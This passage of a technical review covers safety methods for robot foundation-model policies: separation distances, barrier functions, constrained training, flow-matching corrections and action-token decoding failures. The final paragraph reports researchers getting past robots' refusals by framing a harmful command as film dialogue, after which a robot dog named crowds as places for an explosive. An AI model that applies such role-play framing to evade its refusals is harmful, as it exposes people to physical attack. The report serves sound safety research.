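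The result is only as accurate as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 m, before some margins, for a robot covered in proximity sensors, using a top speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 5 cm. But a robot that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s in 0.1 s covers 25 cm, so the 5 cm probably comes from a lower speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that safety calculations must use validated worst-case times and allow for hardware faults.

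Unlike an arm bolted to a table, which can simply brake, a humanoid has to keep its balance while stopping, so its stopping time can depend on a learned policy. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that a humanoid's stopping time depended on its balancing policy and on where it was in its stride. The paper therefore bases its separation distance on the longest stopping time measured and does not present the distance as certified.

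### Building the separation rule into a CBF

The separation formula also gives the highest speed allowed at a given distance d. With a deceleration a and a reaction time T, this is

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a = 2.5 m/s², T = 0.15 s and C = 0.25 m, and listed a human speed of 1.6 m/s. With these values, the robot may move at 0.36 m/s when a person is 0.8 m away, and it has to stop at 0.49 m. If the system could confirm that the person was standing still, the same formula would allow 1.33 m/s at 0.8 m. Much of the lost time therefore comes from assuming that people are always walking towards the robot.

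Parma and colleagues replace this assumption with measurements of the person's speed and acceleration. Their program predicts what would happen if the robot began an emergency stop now, and finds the smallest distance, d_min, during the stop. They define h = d_min − C and apply the CBF condition from the previous section to h. The controller recalculates the robot's motion 500 times a second.

They tested two versions against a standard speed-and-separation module. One version can leave the planned path to avoid the person, while the other mainly slows down along the path and may deviate only within a fixed margin. All three moved a UR10e arm along planned pick-and-place paths, so the tests did not involve a learned policy. The table shows results from 15,000 seconds of simulation with recorded human movements.

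| | Standard module | CBF, free to leave path | CBF, limited deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Path points reached | 100% | 62.9% | 92.9% |
| Average fraction of planned speed | 0.15 | – | 0.81 |

A lap took about six minutes with the standard module and 19 seconds with the version that allowed limited deviation. The version that could leave the path was slightly faster, but it missed more than a third of the path points and moved into the operator's workspace. On the real arm, its average path error was about twice that of the limited-deviation version.

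In real tests, though, the new controller did not always keep the required distance. When a person moved quickly towards the robot, h became negative, sometimes while the robot was still moving towards them. Parma and colleagues explain that the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough, and suggest increasing C. A hard constraint would therefore need a larger margin, which would reduce the gain in speed. The safety calculation also involves computer vision again, because the controller depends on a camera system that tracks the person's skeleton, with a radar-camera sensor as a cross-check.

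Connecting this controller to a VLA would take some work. The version with limited deviation needs the path in advance to slow down along it, but a VLA's action chunk often covers only about a second. After a long stop, the rest of the chunk may be out of date, so the robot should run the policy again before continuing.

Other researchers reduce unnecessary stops by calculating every position the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that these methods let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as the system continuously measures the person's position.

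### Hazards that an envelope cannot recognize

Critics object that fixed envelopes stop useful work and miss dangers that don't show up as a distance, speed or force. The 41 laps in Parma and colleagues' test support the first objection. So does Nesti and colleagues' choice to keep their rover's side zones small, because larger ones would have caused too many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. The second objection applies to a separation monitor, which requires the same distance whether the robot is holding a sponge or a pan of hot oil.

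In the ICML position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that safety should be independent of the policy, though they accept that physical limits alone are not enough. In their view, a physical filter cannot recognize that handing someone a knife is dangerous, while a model that understands the danger is too slow to prevent a collision. They therefore propose two checks. A "decision gate" examines the plan and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. Every command must then pass through an "action gate", which enforces physical limits, before it reaches the motors.

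In the main example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child runs towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot, leaving it holding the pan next to the child. In the proposed system, the monitor detects the heat hazard and increases the required separation from 0.3 m to 1 m. The action gate then slows the robot and sends it to put the pan down farther away. The robot stops only if it can't maintain the larger distance.

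The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments. The paper makes a good case for using more than one kind of check, because each kind misses hazards that another can catch. Its case for independence is less complete, because recognizing a hot pan or a knife will probably require a neural network. Kim, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this network may have learned from the same data as the policy and make the same mistakes. If the network misses the pan, the action gate still enforces a 0.3 m clearance, so the robot keeps its basic collision protection but loses the extra margin for heat.

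A robot with good guardrails still needs a reasonably safe policy, or it will spend much of its time stopped. Hobbs and colleagues likewise intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Kim, Chen and colleagues suggest that policies should learn to avoid commands that the gates would reject. Rodríguez and Sánchez similarly gave their walking robot's planner an explanation of each correction. The average number of repeated unsafe proposals fell from 42 to 17, and the shield corrected the rest.

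## The case for building the constraint into the policy

A filter or shield can respond only to a command that the policy has already produced, and by then the best alternatives may be gone. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) argues that a filter that checks one action at a time does nothing until a collision is imminent, then makes a large correction that can leave the arm stuck. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers train the policy as if every action were allowed and then run it with a component that changes its actions, so the policy never learns to work within the limits.

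These researchers want the policy to generate safe motion in the first place. They can do this by changing how the policy is trained or how it generates motion after training.

### Training against a cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, started from SPOC, one of the navigation policies in the masking experiments. It picks one discrete action at a time, and in this version it can also operate an arm. The researchers let it practise in simulated homes, with a reward for completing the task and a cost for breaking any of five rules. The robot must not:

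- get stuck or collide in a tight corner
- hit something it saw earlier but can no longer see
- disturb fragile objects near its target
- knock down something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touch dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation costs 1. If a violation unfolds over several steps, the cost falls on the last one. Training then tries to solve a constrained problem:

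maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

Here θ stands for the network's weights, J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and b is a budget. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a separate constraint:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of −J_r(θ) + λ · (J_c(θ) − b)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily violations are penalized. After each round of training, the program adds 0.035 × (J_c − b) to λ, where J_c is the policy's average cost and b is the budget. With a budget of 2.3, an average cost of 12 raises λ by 0.34, and an average cost of 1.9 lowers it by 0.014. The multiplier keeps rising until the policy meets the budget. In the researchers' tests, this worked better than any fixed penalty that met the same budget.

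The table compares the result with Flare, which uses reinforcement learning for task reward alone.

| Task | Success, Flare | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, Flare | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost fell by 84%, and success rose slightly. The training also changed how the robot fails. On nearly impossible tasks, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for Flare.

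### Why a cost budget is not a hard constraint

Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of Flare's cost, which is about 2.3 for finding an object. SafeVLA's average cost was 1.9, so it met the constraint while still committing nearly two violations per episode. Constraining the average also does little to limit the worst case. A robot that has 99 clean episodes and then one with 200 collisions averages 2 per episode, which is within the budget.

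A budget of zero would solve this in theory. Costs are never negative, so if the expected cost is zero, the probability of a violation is zero. In practice, the training algorithm estimates the expected cost from a limited number of episodes and improves the policy by trial and error. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that two standard methods, one of them Lagrangian, still violated the constraints in simulation with the budget set to zero.

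The expectation also covers only situations like those in training. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the object-finding task, SafeVLA's average cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above its budget. Hu and colleagues call this kind of training a soft objective because the robot's safety still depends on the model's probabilities.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train on the worst moment of an episode instead of the total cost. If ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, they define the value of a state, leaving aside a discount for later moments, as

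V(s) = max over policies of min over time of ℓ(sₜ)

A negative value means no policy can prevent a violation. In the earlier braking example, the hand is 5 cm from the wall but needs 10 cm to stop, so its current margin is 5 cm and its value is −5 cm.

Tayal and Nambi train a network to estimate this value from camera images, using danger scores from a vision-language model. Training optimizes only task reward where the estimate is safely positive and only safety elsewhere. In five simulated environments, average costs were 21% to 74% lower than with SafeVLA's method. The largest reduction, from 13.4 to 3.5, was for an arm with continuous commands. But average costs were still between 1.3 and 6.9 per episode. Despite the method's name, the trained robot runs without a shield.

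Reinforcement learning also requires the policy to make mistakes somewhere. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts video of an action's results, so that a VLA can learn from predicted safety costs.

### Training with a logical rule

A developer can also train a policy directly on a logical rule. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) do this for transformers that generate states and actions as sequences. They write the rule in a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences, and software converts it into an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the sequence. For "never touch a bomb, and reach a goal", the automaton needs three states: searching, succeeded and failed.

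An ordinary automaton is in exactly one state at a time, so a tiny change in the network's weights usually doesn't change the automaton's output. Training relies on finding which small changes would help, so the researchers use a differentiable automaton, which keeps a probability for each state.

Suppose that each move has a 10% chance of hitting a bomb and a 20% chance of reaching a goal. After one move, the probabilities are 70% searching, 20% succeeded and 10% failed. After two, they are 49%, 34% and 17%. If the sequence ends there, the rule holds with probability 0.34, and the logic loss is −ln(0.34), or about 1.08. Every step uses only multiplication and addition, so the program can calculate how each weight affects this loss. It averages the probability over sampled sequences and combines the logic loss with the usual imitation loss:

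L = α · L_logic + (1 − α) · L_imitation

The researchers tested this in a small grid world with two kinds of transformer. The original Decision Transformer hit a bomb every time, and setting α to 0.4 or below didn't help. At 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached a goal every time. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. Its compliance with "never touch a bomb" rose from 35% to 50%, and with the full rule only from 1.8% to 4.7%. Training with this loss can evidently teach a policy a rule, but not reliably, and nothing blocks a forbidden move when the policy runs.

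### Giving the model the rule as an input

Training a policy on one rule fixes that rule in the weights. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts π0.5 to take an STL formula as an input alongside the camera images and the instruction. A small network reads the formula as a graph of its operators and thresholds and turns it into extra tokens for the VLA. The researchers first trained this network to predict a path's robustness, or margin, under the formula.

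They then trained the complete policy in two stages. The policy first imitated flights that satisfied a given formula. Next, it learned from pairs of flights with the same task and formula, where one flight satisfied the formula and the other broke it.

The tests used a simulated drone in warehouses, and the policy output continuous positions.

| Formulas | Rule kept, before | Rule kept, after | Task success, before | Task success, after |
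|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

Comparing flights seems to have been important. When the researchers instead trained the policy to maximise robustness directly, it followed the familiar rules in up to 78.8% of flights, but task success fell to 45.0%.

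One set of weights can therefore adapt to many rules. The formulas in these tests limited only the drone's coordinates over time, so the results don't show how well the method would handle a rule about people. The drone also broke its rule in 18% to 25% of flights, because the formula influences the policy without restricting what it can output.

### Correcting the motion while the model generates it

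Other researchers leave the weights alone and intervene during generation. English and colleagues use a version of π0.5 whose flow-matching head turns random noise into ten future actions in ten small steps, called denoising steps. After each denoising step, their program does the following:

1. It adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict the hand's path.
2. It checks the stepwise barrier condition, hⱼ ≥ (1 − γ) · hⱼ₋₁, along the whole path, where h is the distance to the obstacle minus 1 cm.
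3. If the condition fails, it finds the smallest change to the chunk that restores it.
4. It passes the corrected chunk to the next denoising step.

Suppose the unfinished chunk moves the hand forward 1 cm in each of ten actions, but the safe region ends after 8 cm. With γ = 1, the hand only has to stay inside the region. A filter that checks one action at a time would allow eight full steps and then stop the hand. The smallest change to the whole chunk that keeps the hand inside the region shortens every step to 0.8 cm. The network then continues from the corrected chunk and may turn it into a path around the obstacle.

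The program also corrects the chunk after the last denoising step, so the predicted path satisfies the condition if the solver finds a solution. A filter applied only to the finished chunk would give the same guarantee, but the earlier corrections let the network adapt the rest of the movement. As with AEGIS, the guarantee covers only the hand.

On Hu and colleagues' SafeLIBERO benchmark, the method beat AEGIS on both safety and task success.

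| Method | Collision-free | Task success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| Correction during denoising | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

English and colleagues attribute the large gain on long tasks to the network's ability to adapt to each correction. That is plausible, but one weakness of the comparison is that their program received exact obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find the obstacle with cameras. Agarwal's version of the AEGIS filter, given exact positions and guarding only the hand, had collisions in 21.9% of episodes in a somewhat different test, not far from the 17.2% in this comparison.

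The new method also appears to have had more time per episode. On one task, the unfiltered policy never succeeded and its episodes averaged exactly 300 steps, which suggests a 300-step limit. On the harder version of that task, episodes with the new method averaged 484 steps. AEGIS corrects single actions, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of checking a whole chunk from the benefit of checking it during denoising. A comparison with a filter that corrects a finished chunk, like that of Cui and colleagues, would help separate the two.

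*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, an anonymous journal submission, reports results on a real SO-101 arm with π0. It combines the safety margins of all steps in a chunk into one smooth value. The usual formula for this is

h = −(1/κ) · ln Σ exp(−κ · hⱼ)

which never exceeds the smallest margin. With κ = 1 per centimetre, margins of 2 cm and 3 cm give 1.69 cm. Keeping this value above zero therefore keeps every step safe.

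In more than 150 trials across three versions, the unmodified policy stayed safe in 15% of its trials and succeeded in 75%. With an external filter, both rates were 68%. With the barrier inside the denoising process, the policy stayed safe in 100% of its trials and succeeded in 77%. If about 50 of the trials used the internal barrier, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 6%, even though no violations occurred.

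### When the unfinished movement is misleading

A policy's estimate of the final movement can be inaccurate while the action chunk is unfinished. Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, give the example of a policy that could still pass a wine glass on the left or the right. Its estimate is the average of the two paths, which may go straight through the glass. This mainly affects gradient guidance, which uses the estimate to nudge each denoising step towards a lower collision cost. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) adds that guidance can't guarantee a feasible result.

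Bhattacharya and colleagues also criticise barrier methods because they can push a movement out of an obstacle but don't redraw it on the other side. The movement can then get stuck. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025), which presents a planner with barrier functions, measures how often this happens as a "trap rate".

CS-Pi instead lets the policy finish a chunk and finds the nearest safe one. It mixes noise into this safe chunk and has the policy denoise it again, repeating the process until the policy's own output is safe. The safe chunk makes up k/(k + δ) of the mixture, where δ is the distance between the policy's chunk and the safe one and k is a constant. With k = 1, a distance of 0.25 gives 80% safe chunk and 20% noise. A distance of 4 gives 20% safe chunk and 80% noise, which lets the policy choose the other side of the glass. If no output is safe after a set number of attempts, the program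 can execute the nearest safe chunk.

CS-Pi completed a simulated shelf task without a collision in 81% of trials, compared with 55% for executing the nearest safe chunk and 32% for gradient guidance. On a real Franka arm with π0.5, its rate was 55%, compared with 40% for the nearest safe chunk.

### What this means for action tokens

Like masking, CS-Pi aims for the policy's own distribution restricted to safe movements, but it does so without using any token probabilities.

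Flow matching has an advantage for arms because an unfinished chunk already contains a number for every dimension at every time step, so a program can check the whole path while it is still rough. The first few FAST tokens don't allow this, but the ordered tokens of Liu and colleagues come closer because they start with a rough version of the movement.

Developers therefore have little safety reason to switch an arm from flow matching to tokens, although none of these experiments compares a masked token policy with a constrained flow-matching policy on the same robot. Some of the largest new models also don't use action tokens. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that generates motion in four flow-matching steps.

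The case for tokens is stronger when each token is a complete action, as in SPOC, because a mask then restricts each choice exactly. Flow-matching methods can only approximate this restriction.

### New rules and new training

The main objection to training a constraint into a policy is that rules change. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that no training set covers every situation, such as a wine glass next to a drawer the robot has to open. Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA for 15 to 25 million steps per task on eight H100 GPUs, and a hospital can't repeat that training to close a corridor to its robots for an afternoon.

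Some trained behaviour does carry over. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify five further kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's average cost for these was about 0.5, compared with nearly 10 for the original SPOC. But the original five rules already covered at least 95% of these violations, so the test provides little evidence about rules that are really new. Logic-VLA can accept new rules without retraining if a developer can write them in its formula language, but it doesn't enforce them.

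A developer can also combine training with enforcement at run time, as Kapoor and colleagues did when they added SafeDec's mask to SafeVLA. Ma and colleagues use the same safeguard both in training and at run time. At each denoising step, their program moves the chunk in the direction the network proposes, but no further than the boundary. If the limit is 5 cm, the current value is 4 cm and the network proposes adding 2 cm, the program adds only 1 cm. If the initial noise is within the limits, the finished chunk is too.

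During training, lengthening a blocked step has no effect, so the network can reduce its error only by changing the step's direction. It learns to move along the boundary instead of pushing against it. On four manipulation tasks with position limits, π0.5 succeeded in 80.3% of trials with this method and 77.3% when the program only cut off unsafe motion at run time. Without limits, it succeeded in 75.3%. Another model, Fast-WAM, succeeded in 82.0% with the method, slightly below its 83.3% without limits. The method kept every step within the limits for both models.

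The proof requires a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. A box-shaped workspace or a speed limit qualifies. The space around a vase doesn't, because a line from one side to the other passes through the vase, so something else would first have to choose which side the robot stays on. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) also enforces safety in both training and use, but for rules where a program can only return yes or no, such as whether a particular arm position is permitted.

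If an operator tightens a position limit after training, Ma and colleagues' program can enforce the new limit immediately. But the policy hasn't learned to work within that limit, so the robot may complete fewer tasks until the developer retrains the policy.

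## How the guarantees fail

Every guarantee described so far depends on conditions, and if one of them is false, even a correct proof won't stop the robot from hitting someone. The conditions fall into four groups:

- the policy's output decodes into a movement
- the system knows where the robot and nearby objects are
- the robot moves as the system predicts
- the rule describes the actual danger

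In their survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) write that safe control provides rigorous tools for enforcing low-level limits, but only "under modeled dynamics". That qualification covers the third condition and part of the second. The other two have had less attention, even though a filter can't correct an output that doesn't decode, and it enforces a badly chosen rule as strictly as a good one.

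### Tokens that don't decode

A policy that uses FAST tokens can produce a sequence that doesn't correspond to any movement. A chunk needs exactly one wave coefficient for each of its numbers, but one FAST token may stand for a single coefficient and another for a long run of zeros. If the tokens expand to one coefficient too many or too few, the coefficients don't fit the detokenizer's table of time steps by dimensions, and decoding fails. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models don't have this problem, because a text can be any length.

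In *ReAT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a policy they had trained to stack buckets with a real arm generated token sequences that could not be decoded. Each chunk had 16 steps of seven numbers, so a valid sequence had to expand to exactly 112 coefficients. They gave the policy camera images and joint readings from 300 moments in nine held-out demonstrations and tried to decode its output. When the policy sampled its tokens, 263 sequences (88%) were invalid. When it always took the most probable token, 251 (84%) were. Every invalid sequence had the wrong number of coefficients. The demonstrators' own movements, converted to tokens, decoded in all 300 cases, so the errors came from the policy, not the tokenizer.

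These percentages don't apply to FAST policies in general. The network had only four layers, and the researchers had recorded only 90 demonstrations. The 300 moments came from nine recordings of one task, so many probably resembled each other. In Chan and Kao's experiments, π0-FAST, a much larger model, completed tasks on a real arm, which would have been very unlikely if seven out of eight chunks had failed to decode. But other people have had the problem too. On the FAST page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, users have opened discussions with titles such as "Action Decoding Errors".

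A developer therefore has to decide what the robot does when a sequence doesn't decode.

### Holding still

Liu, Han and colleagues recommend that the robot do nothing until the policy produces a valid sequence. For an empty hand above a table, this is usually safe. It can be dangerous if the robot is already doing something:

- A hand moving at 1 m/s still needs 10 cm to stop, as in the earlier braking example.
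- If the arm has pinned someone's fingers against the table, holding its position keeps them there.
- A kettle that stops while tilted continues to pour.
- A humanoid that freezes in the middle of a step may fall.

"Do nothing" is also easy to program incorrectly. Pertsch and colleagues scale actions to a range of −1 to 1. Suppose this range represents displacements from −1 to +5 cm. If a program replaces a missing chunk with zeros before reversing the scaling, each zero becomes the middle of the range, and the hand moves 2 cm forward at every step. If the actions are absolute positions, the hand goes to the middle of its workspace. A safe hold has to use the robot's measured position and, ideally, a controller that also limits force.

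A robot that holds still may also stay stuck. If the policy always takes the most probable token and nothing in the scene changes, it receives almost the same image and may repeat the invalid sequence. Sampling avoids this, but with 88% of sequences invalid, the policy would need about eight attempts on average to generate a valid one, if attempts fail independently.

### Padding or truncating

A program could instead pad a sequence with zeros if it is too short, or cut off the end if it is too long. Liu, Han and colleagues call this catastrophic, because a missing coefficient shifts all the later ones into the wrong positions.

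The four-step FAST example from the opening section shows how. The forward movement had the coefficients 10, −4, 0, 0. If the action also has a sideways dimension with the same scaling and no movement, that dimension's coefficients are all zero. FAST lists the slowest wave of each dimension first, so the combined sequence is 10, 0, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

Suppose the policy should begin with the token for "10, 0" but outputs the token for "10" alone. The other tokens are correct, so the sequence expands to 10, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which is one coefficient short. Padding it with a zero makes it decodable, but the −4 is now in the place for sideways movement. The hand moves 2.5 cm forward and 1 cm to the side at every step, and ends up 4 cm to one side of where it should be.

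If the policy had left out the last zero instead, padding would have restored the right movement exactly. The program can't distinguish the two cases, because both sequences are one coefficient short.

Padding is the hardest of the responses to defend because the robot would execute a motion that no demonstrator performed and the model did not choose, so the policy's usual behaviour would be no guide to it. A safety filter after the detokenizer would still check the padded movement against known obstacles.

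### Restricting the decoder

Lee and colleagues' mask for FAST prevents the problem by allowing only tokens from which the sequence can still reach the right total. This is better than padding afterwards because the model conditions each later token on the earlier ones. For example, after picking "10" alone, it can still pick a token that begins with the zero for sideways movement. The mask guarantees only the format, so the decoded chunk still needs a safety check.

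A stricter approach allows only token sequences that occurred in training. These came from real demonstrations, so they may look like a list of approved movements. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction in *Beyond Reconstruction* on 66 combinations of 22 learned tokenizers and three simulated manipulation tasks. At each position, the policy could choose only a token that continued some sequence from the training data.

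The restriction increased the error in the predicted actions in 64 of the 66 combinations. The other two were uninformative ties, because their tokenizers had reduced all the training data to two sequences. Task success fell in 53 combinations, rose in 11 and stayed the same in the two ties. The average drop was between 15 and 20 percentage points, depending on the task.

Good policies evidently need sequences they have never seen. Except in the two ties, the unrestricted policies reproduced the demonstrator's exact sequence in at most 3.8% of cases. With 128 tokens to choose from in each of eight positions, the demonstrations cover almost none of the roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ possible sequences. The restriction may also cause the problem of tokens A and B. Once the policy has picked its first few tokens, the only continuations it has seen may belong to a quite different movement.

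These learned tokenizers could already decode every sequence, so the experiment concerned familiar movements rather than valid formats, and its results don't count against Lee and colleagues' mask. It measured error and task success, not collisions. Still, there is little reason to expect a familiar sequence to be safe in a new place. Reaching 20 cm forward was safe for the demonstrator because no one was standing there, but a robot repeating that movement elsewhere could hit someone.

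Chen and colleagues also explain why a policy's mistakes can be much larger than its training results suggest. In a simplified notation, the expected error of a decoded chunk is

E = p · e₁ + (1 − p) · e₂

where p is the probability that the policy generates the demonstrator's exact sequence, e₁ is the average error when it does, and e₂ is the average error when it doesn't. Training the tokenizer reduces e₁, and training the policy raises p. Neither directly limits e₂. If p is 4% and e₁ is 1 mm, an e₂ of 5 mm gives an expected error of about 5 mm, while an e₂ of 50 mm gives 48 mm.

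One remedy is to alter some tokens while training the tokenizer, which teaches the decoder to produce nearly the right movement from a slightly wrong sequence. Combined with a change that makes the tokens easier to predict, this raised task success by 11.3 points on average in simulation and by 36.7 points on real robots. Training this way makes large errors less likely but doesn't limit how large they can be.

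### A tokenizer that always decodes

Liu, Han and colleagues argue that a tokenizer should have "total decodability", so that every possible token sequence decodes to a complete chunk of actions. Simple bins have this property, as do most learned codebooks. Their own tokenizer, OAT, compresses 32 steps of motion into eight ordered tokens, with the rough path first and the details later. It learns this order because a random number of tokens at the end of the sequence are hidden during training.

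With OAT, the policy can stop early and still produce a complete movement. In simulated LIBERO tasks, OAT succeeded in 11.7% of trials with one token, 39.8% with two, 46.4% with four and 56.3% with all eight. Training it without hiding tokens lowered success with all eight to 35.2%.

ReAT, a tokenizer designed by Zhan and colleagues, works similarly, but each token corrects the error left by the previous ones. The table combines the two groups' tests on real arms and shows successes in 20 trials.

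| Policy | Every sequence decodes | Placing a ball | Stacking cups | Stacking buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (continuous output) | no tokens | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Bins | yes | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| FAST | no | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| QueST (learned, unordered) | yes | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| OAT, eight tokens | yes | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| ReAT, eight tokens | yes | – | – | 14 |

Zhan and colleagues observed decoding failures with FAST on the real arm, but these alone don't explain the results. The policy using binned tokens, which always decode, also failed every bucket trial, as did the continuous policy, so the task was evidently hard for other reasons too.

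A program that checks the rough path after the first few ordered tokens has to check it again at the end, because later tokens can change the path. Stopping early avoids the second check but makes the motion less accurate. When OAT used only the first few tokens, the robot's hand often got close to the target but not close enough to push the ball into a cup. An error of that size could also make the robot hit an obstacle when the clearance is narrow.

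Total decodability removes an accidental warning that the policy is confused. When a FAST sequence fails to decode, the developer knows that something has gone wrong, and Liu, Han and colleagues describe the failure as a "necessary safety assertion". A confused policy with OAT or ReAT tokens produces a chunk that looks like any other, and the robot executes it. A developer who switches from FAST may therefore need another way to detect confusion. Zhan and colleagues limit each of ReAT's commands to the range in the training data, but they note that "output bounds do not guarantee safe motion".

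### Decoding to a slightly different path

A sequence that decodes properly can also move the robot along the wrong path, because small rounding errors add up. In *ActionCodec2*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted LIBERO demonstrations to tokens and back, then replayed them without new camera images. With FAST, each step was within 1 mm of the original, but the hand drifted about 40 mm over an episode, and 90% of the replays completed the task. A working policy receives new images after each chunk and can correct some of this drift.

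ActionCodec2 keeps the position decoded from its tokens from drifting away from the hand's actual position by adding the accumulated rounding error to the next movement. Suppose the tokenizer can represent only movements of 0 or 10 mm, and the hand moves 3.4 mm three times. Rounding each movement separately gives 0, 0 and 0, so the decoded position ends up 10.2 mm behind the hand. ActionCodec2 also rounds the first movement to 0, but it adds the 3.4 mm error to the second movement. The total of 6.8 mm rounds to 10 mm, which puts the decoded position 3.2 mm ahead. Subtracting that from the third movement leaves 0.2 mm, which rounds to 0. The decoded position is never more than 5 mm off.

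To guarantee a maximum error ε along one axis, the tokenizer needs

N = ⌈1 + Δ/(2ε)⌉

basic movements, where Δ is the range of possible displacements in one step and the brackets mean rounding up. An arm that can move 80 mm either way has a range of 160 mm, so an error limit of 5 mm requires 17 movements. The largest is 80 mm, which also caps the length of each step, as bins do.

In the replay test, this kept the drift below 5 mm, and 97% of the replays succeeded. An assessor could use the 5 mm figure to calculate the actual clearance in the training data. The figure doesn't limit what the policy does at run time, because the policy then chooses the tokens itself and there is no original path to compare them with.

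### Wrong positions and wrong predictions

Even when a movement is valid, the system must predict where it will take the robot and what is there. A safety margin can cover errors in these predictions that have a known maximum. Suppose the hand must stay at least 5 cm from a glass, the cameras can misplace the glass by up to 2 cm, and the hand can overshoot its target by up to 1 cm. The filter then has to keep the hand's target at least 8 cm from the glass's estimated position. A margin can also cover the random errors of about 1 cm that lowered compliance in SafeDec's noise test.

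Other errors have no maximum, so no fixed margin can be relied on to cover them. In some of the collisions that still occurred with AEGIS, the vision-language model had identified the wrong object, so the filter was protecting something else. A wider margin around the hand also doesn't stop the elbow from hitting something if the program doesn't model the elbow. These cases require a different sensor or a more complete model, or, if neither is possible, a limit on force that still applies after contact.

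A robot can detect many errors in its motion model by comparing its joint sensor readings with the model's prediction after each step, and it can switch to the backup controller if they differ by more than the margin allows. This check doesn't reveal an object that the cameras missed, at least until the robot touches it. An accurate estimate of the robot's surroundings can also be out of date by the time the robot acts on it.

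### When the rule itself is wrong

Suppose a robot pouring boiling water must stay at least 20 cm from people, move no faster than 0.25 m/s and press with no more than 50 N. It holds a kettle with the spout 30 cm above a mug and slowly tilts the kettle. Someone reaches for the mug, and the water lands on their hand. The robot has obeyed every limit, and its measurements of its own position and the person's were perfect. A protective stop that kept the kettle tilted would make the injury worse. Even if the robot turned the kettle upright at once, the water already in the air would keep falling for up to a quarter of a second.

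Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*) that this dependence on context distinguishes robots from chatbots. A chatbot can treat instructions for building a bomb as dangerous whoever asks for them, but whether a request to a robot is dangerous can depend on what is in the room. Their co-author Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of the kettle, whose tilt, flow rate and path are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

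An engineer who thinks of this danger can write a rule for it, such as "do not tilt the kettle unless the area below the spout is clear". It is harder to think of every such rule before the robot enters someone's kitchen. The essay *open questions in physical ai safety* gives the example of a robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove, which even a perfect collision filter would allow. The essay also describes collisions and excessive force as well handled by existing methods, which seems too optimistic given how often robots with filters hit obstacles in the experiments above.

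Other rules concern the order of events. Kim, Park and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety:

- physical safety, which concerns harm to people and objects
- procedural safety, which concerns doing steps in the right order and keeping their preconditions true
- operational safety, which concerns stopping when it is no longer justifiable to continue
- semantic safety, which concerns dangerous instructions and misunderstood goals

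Limits on distance, speed and force directly address only harm from contact with the robot. A robot can leave a cupboard door open at head height without breaking any of these limits, and someone may be injured by walking into it ten minutes later.

Deliberate misuse can also exploit gaps in the rules. Barez and colleagues used text prompts to manipulate several robots controlled by AI models. The robots refused direct commands such as "hit that person", but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film. In one test, a robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device. A collision filter would not have helped, because a robot can carry a bomb to a crowd without touching anyone.

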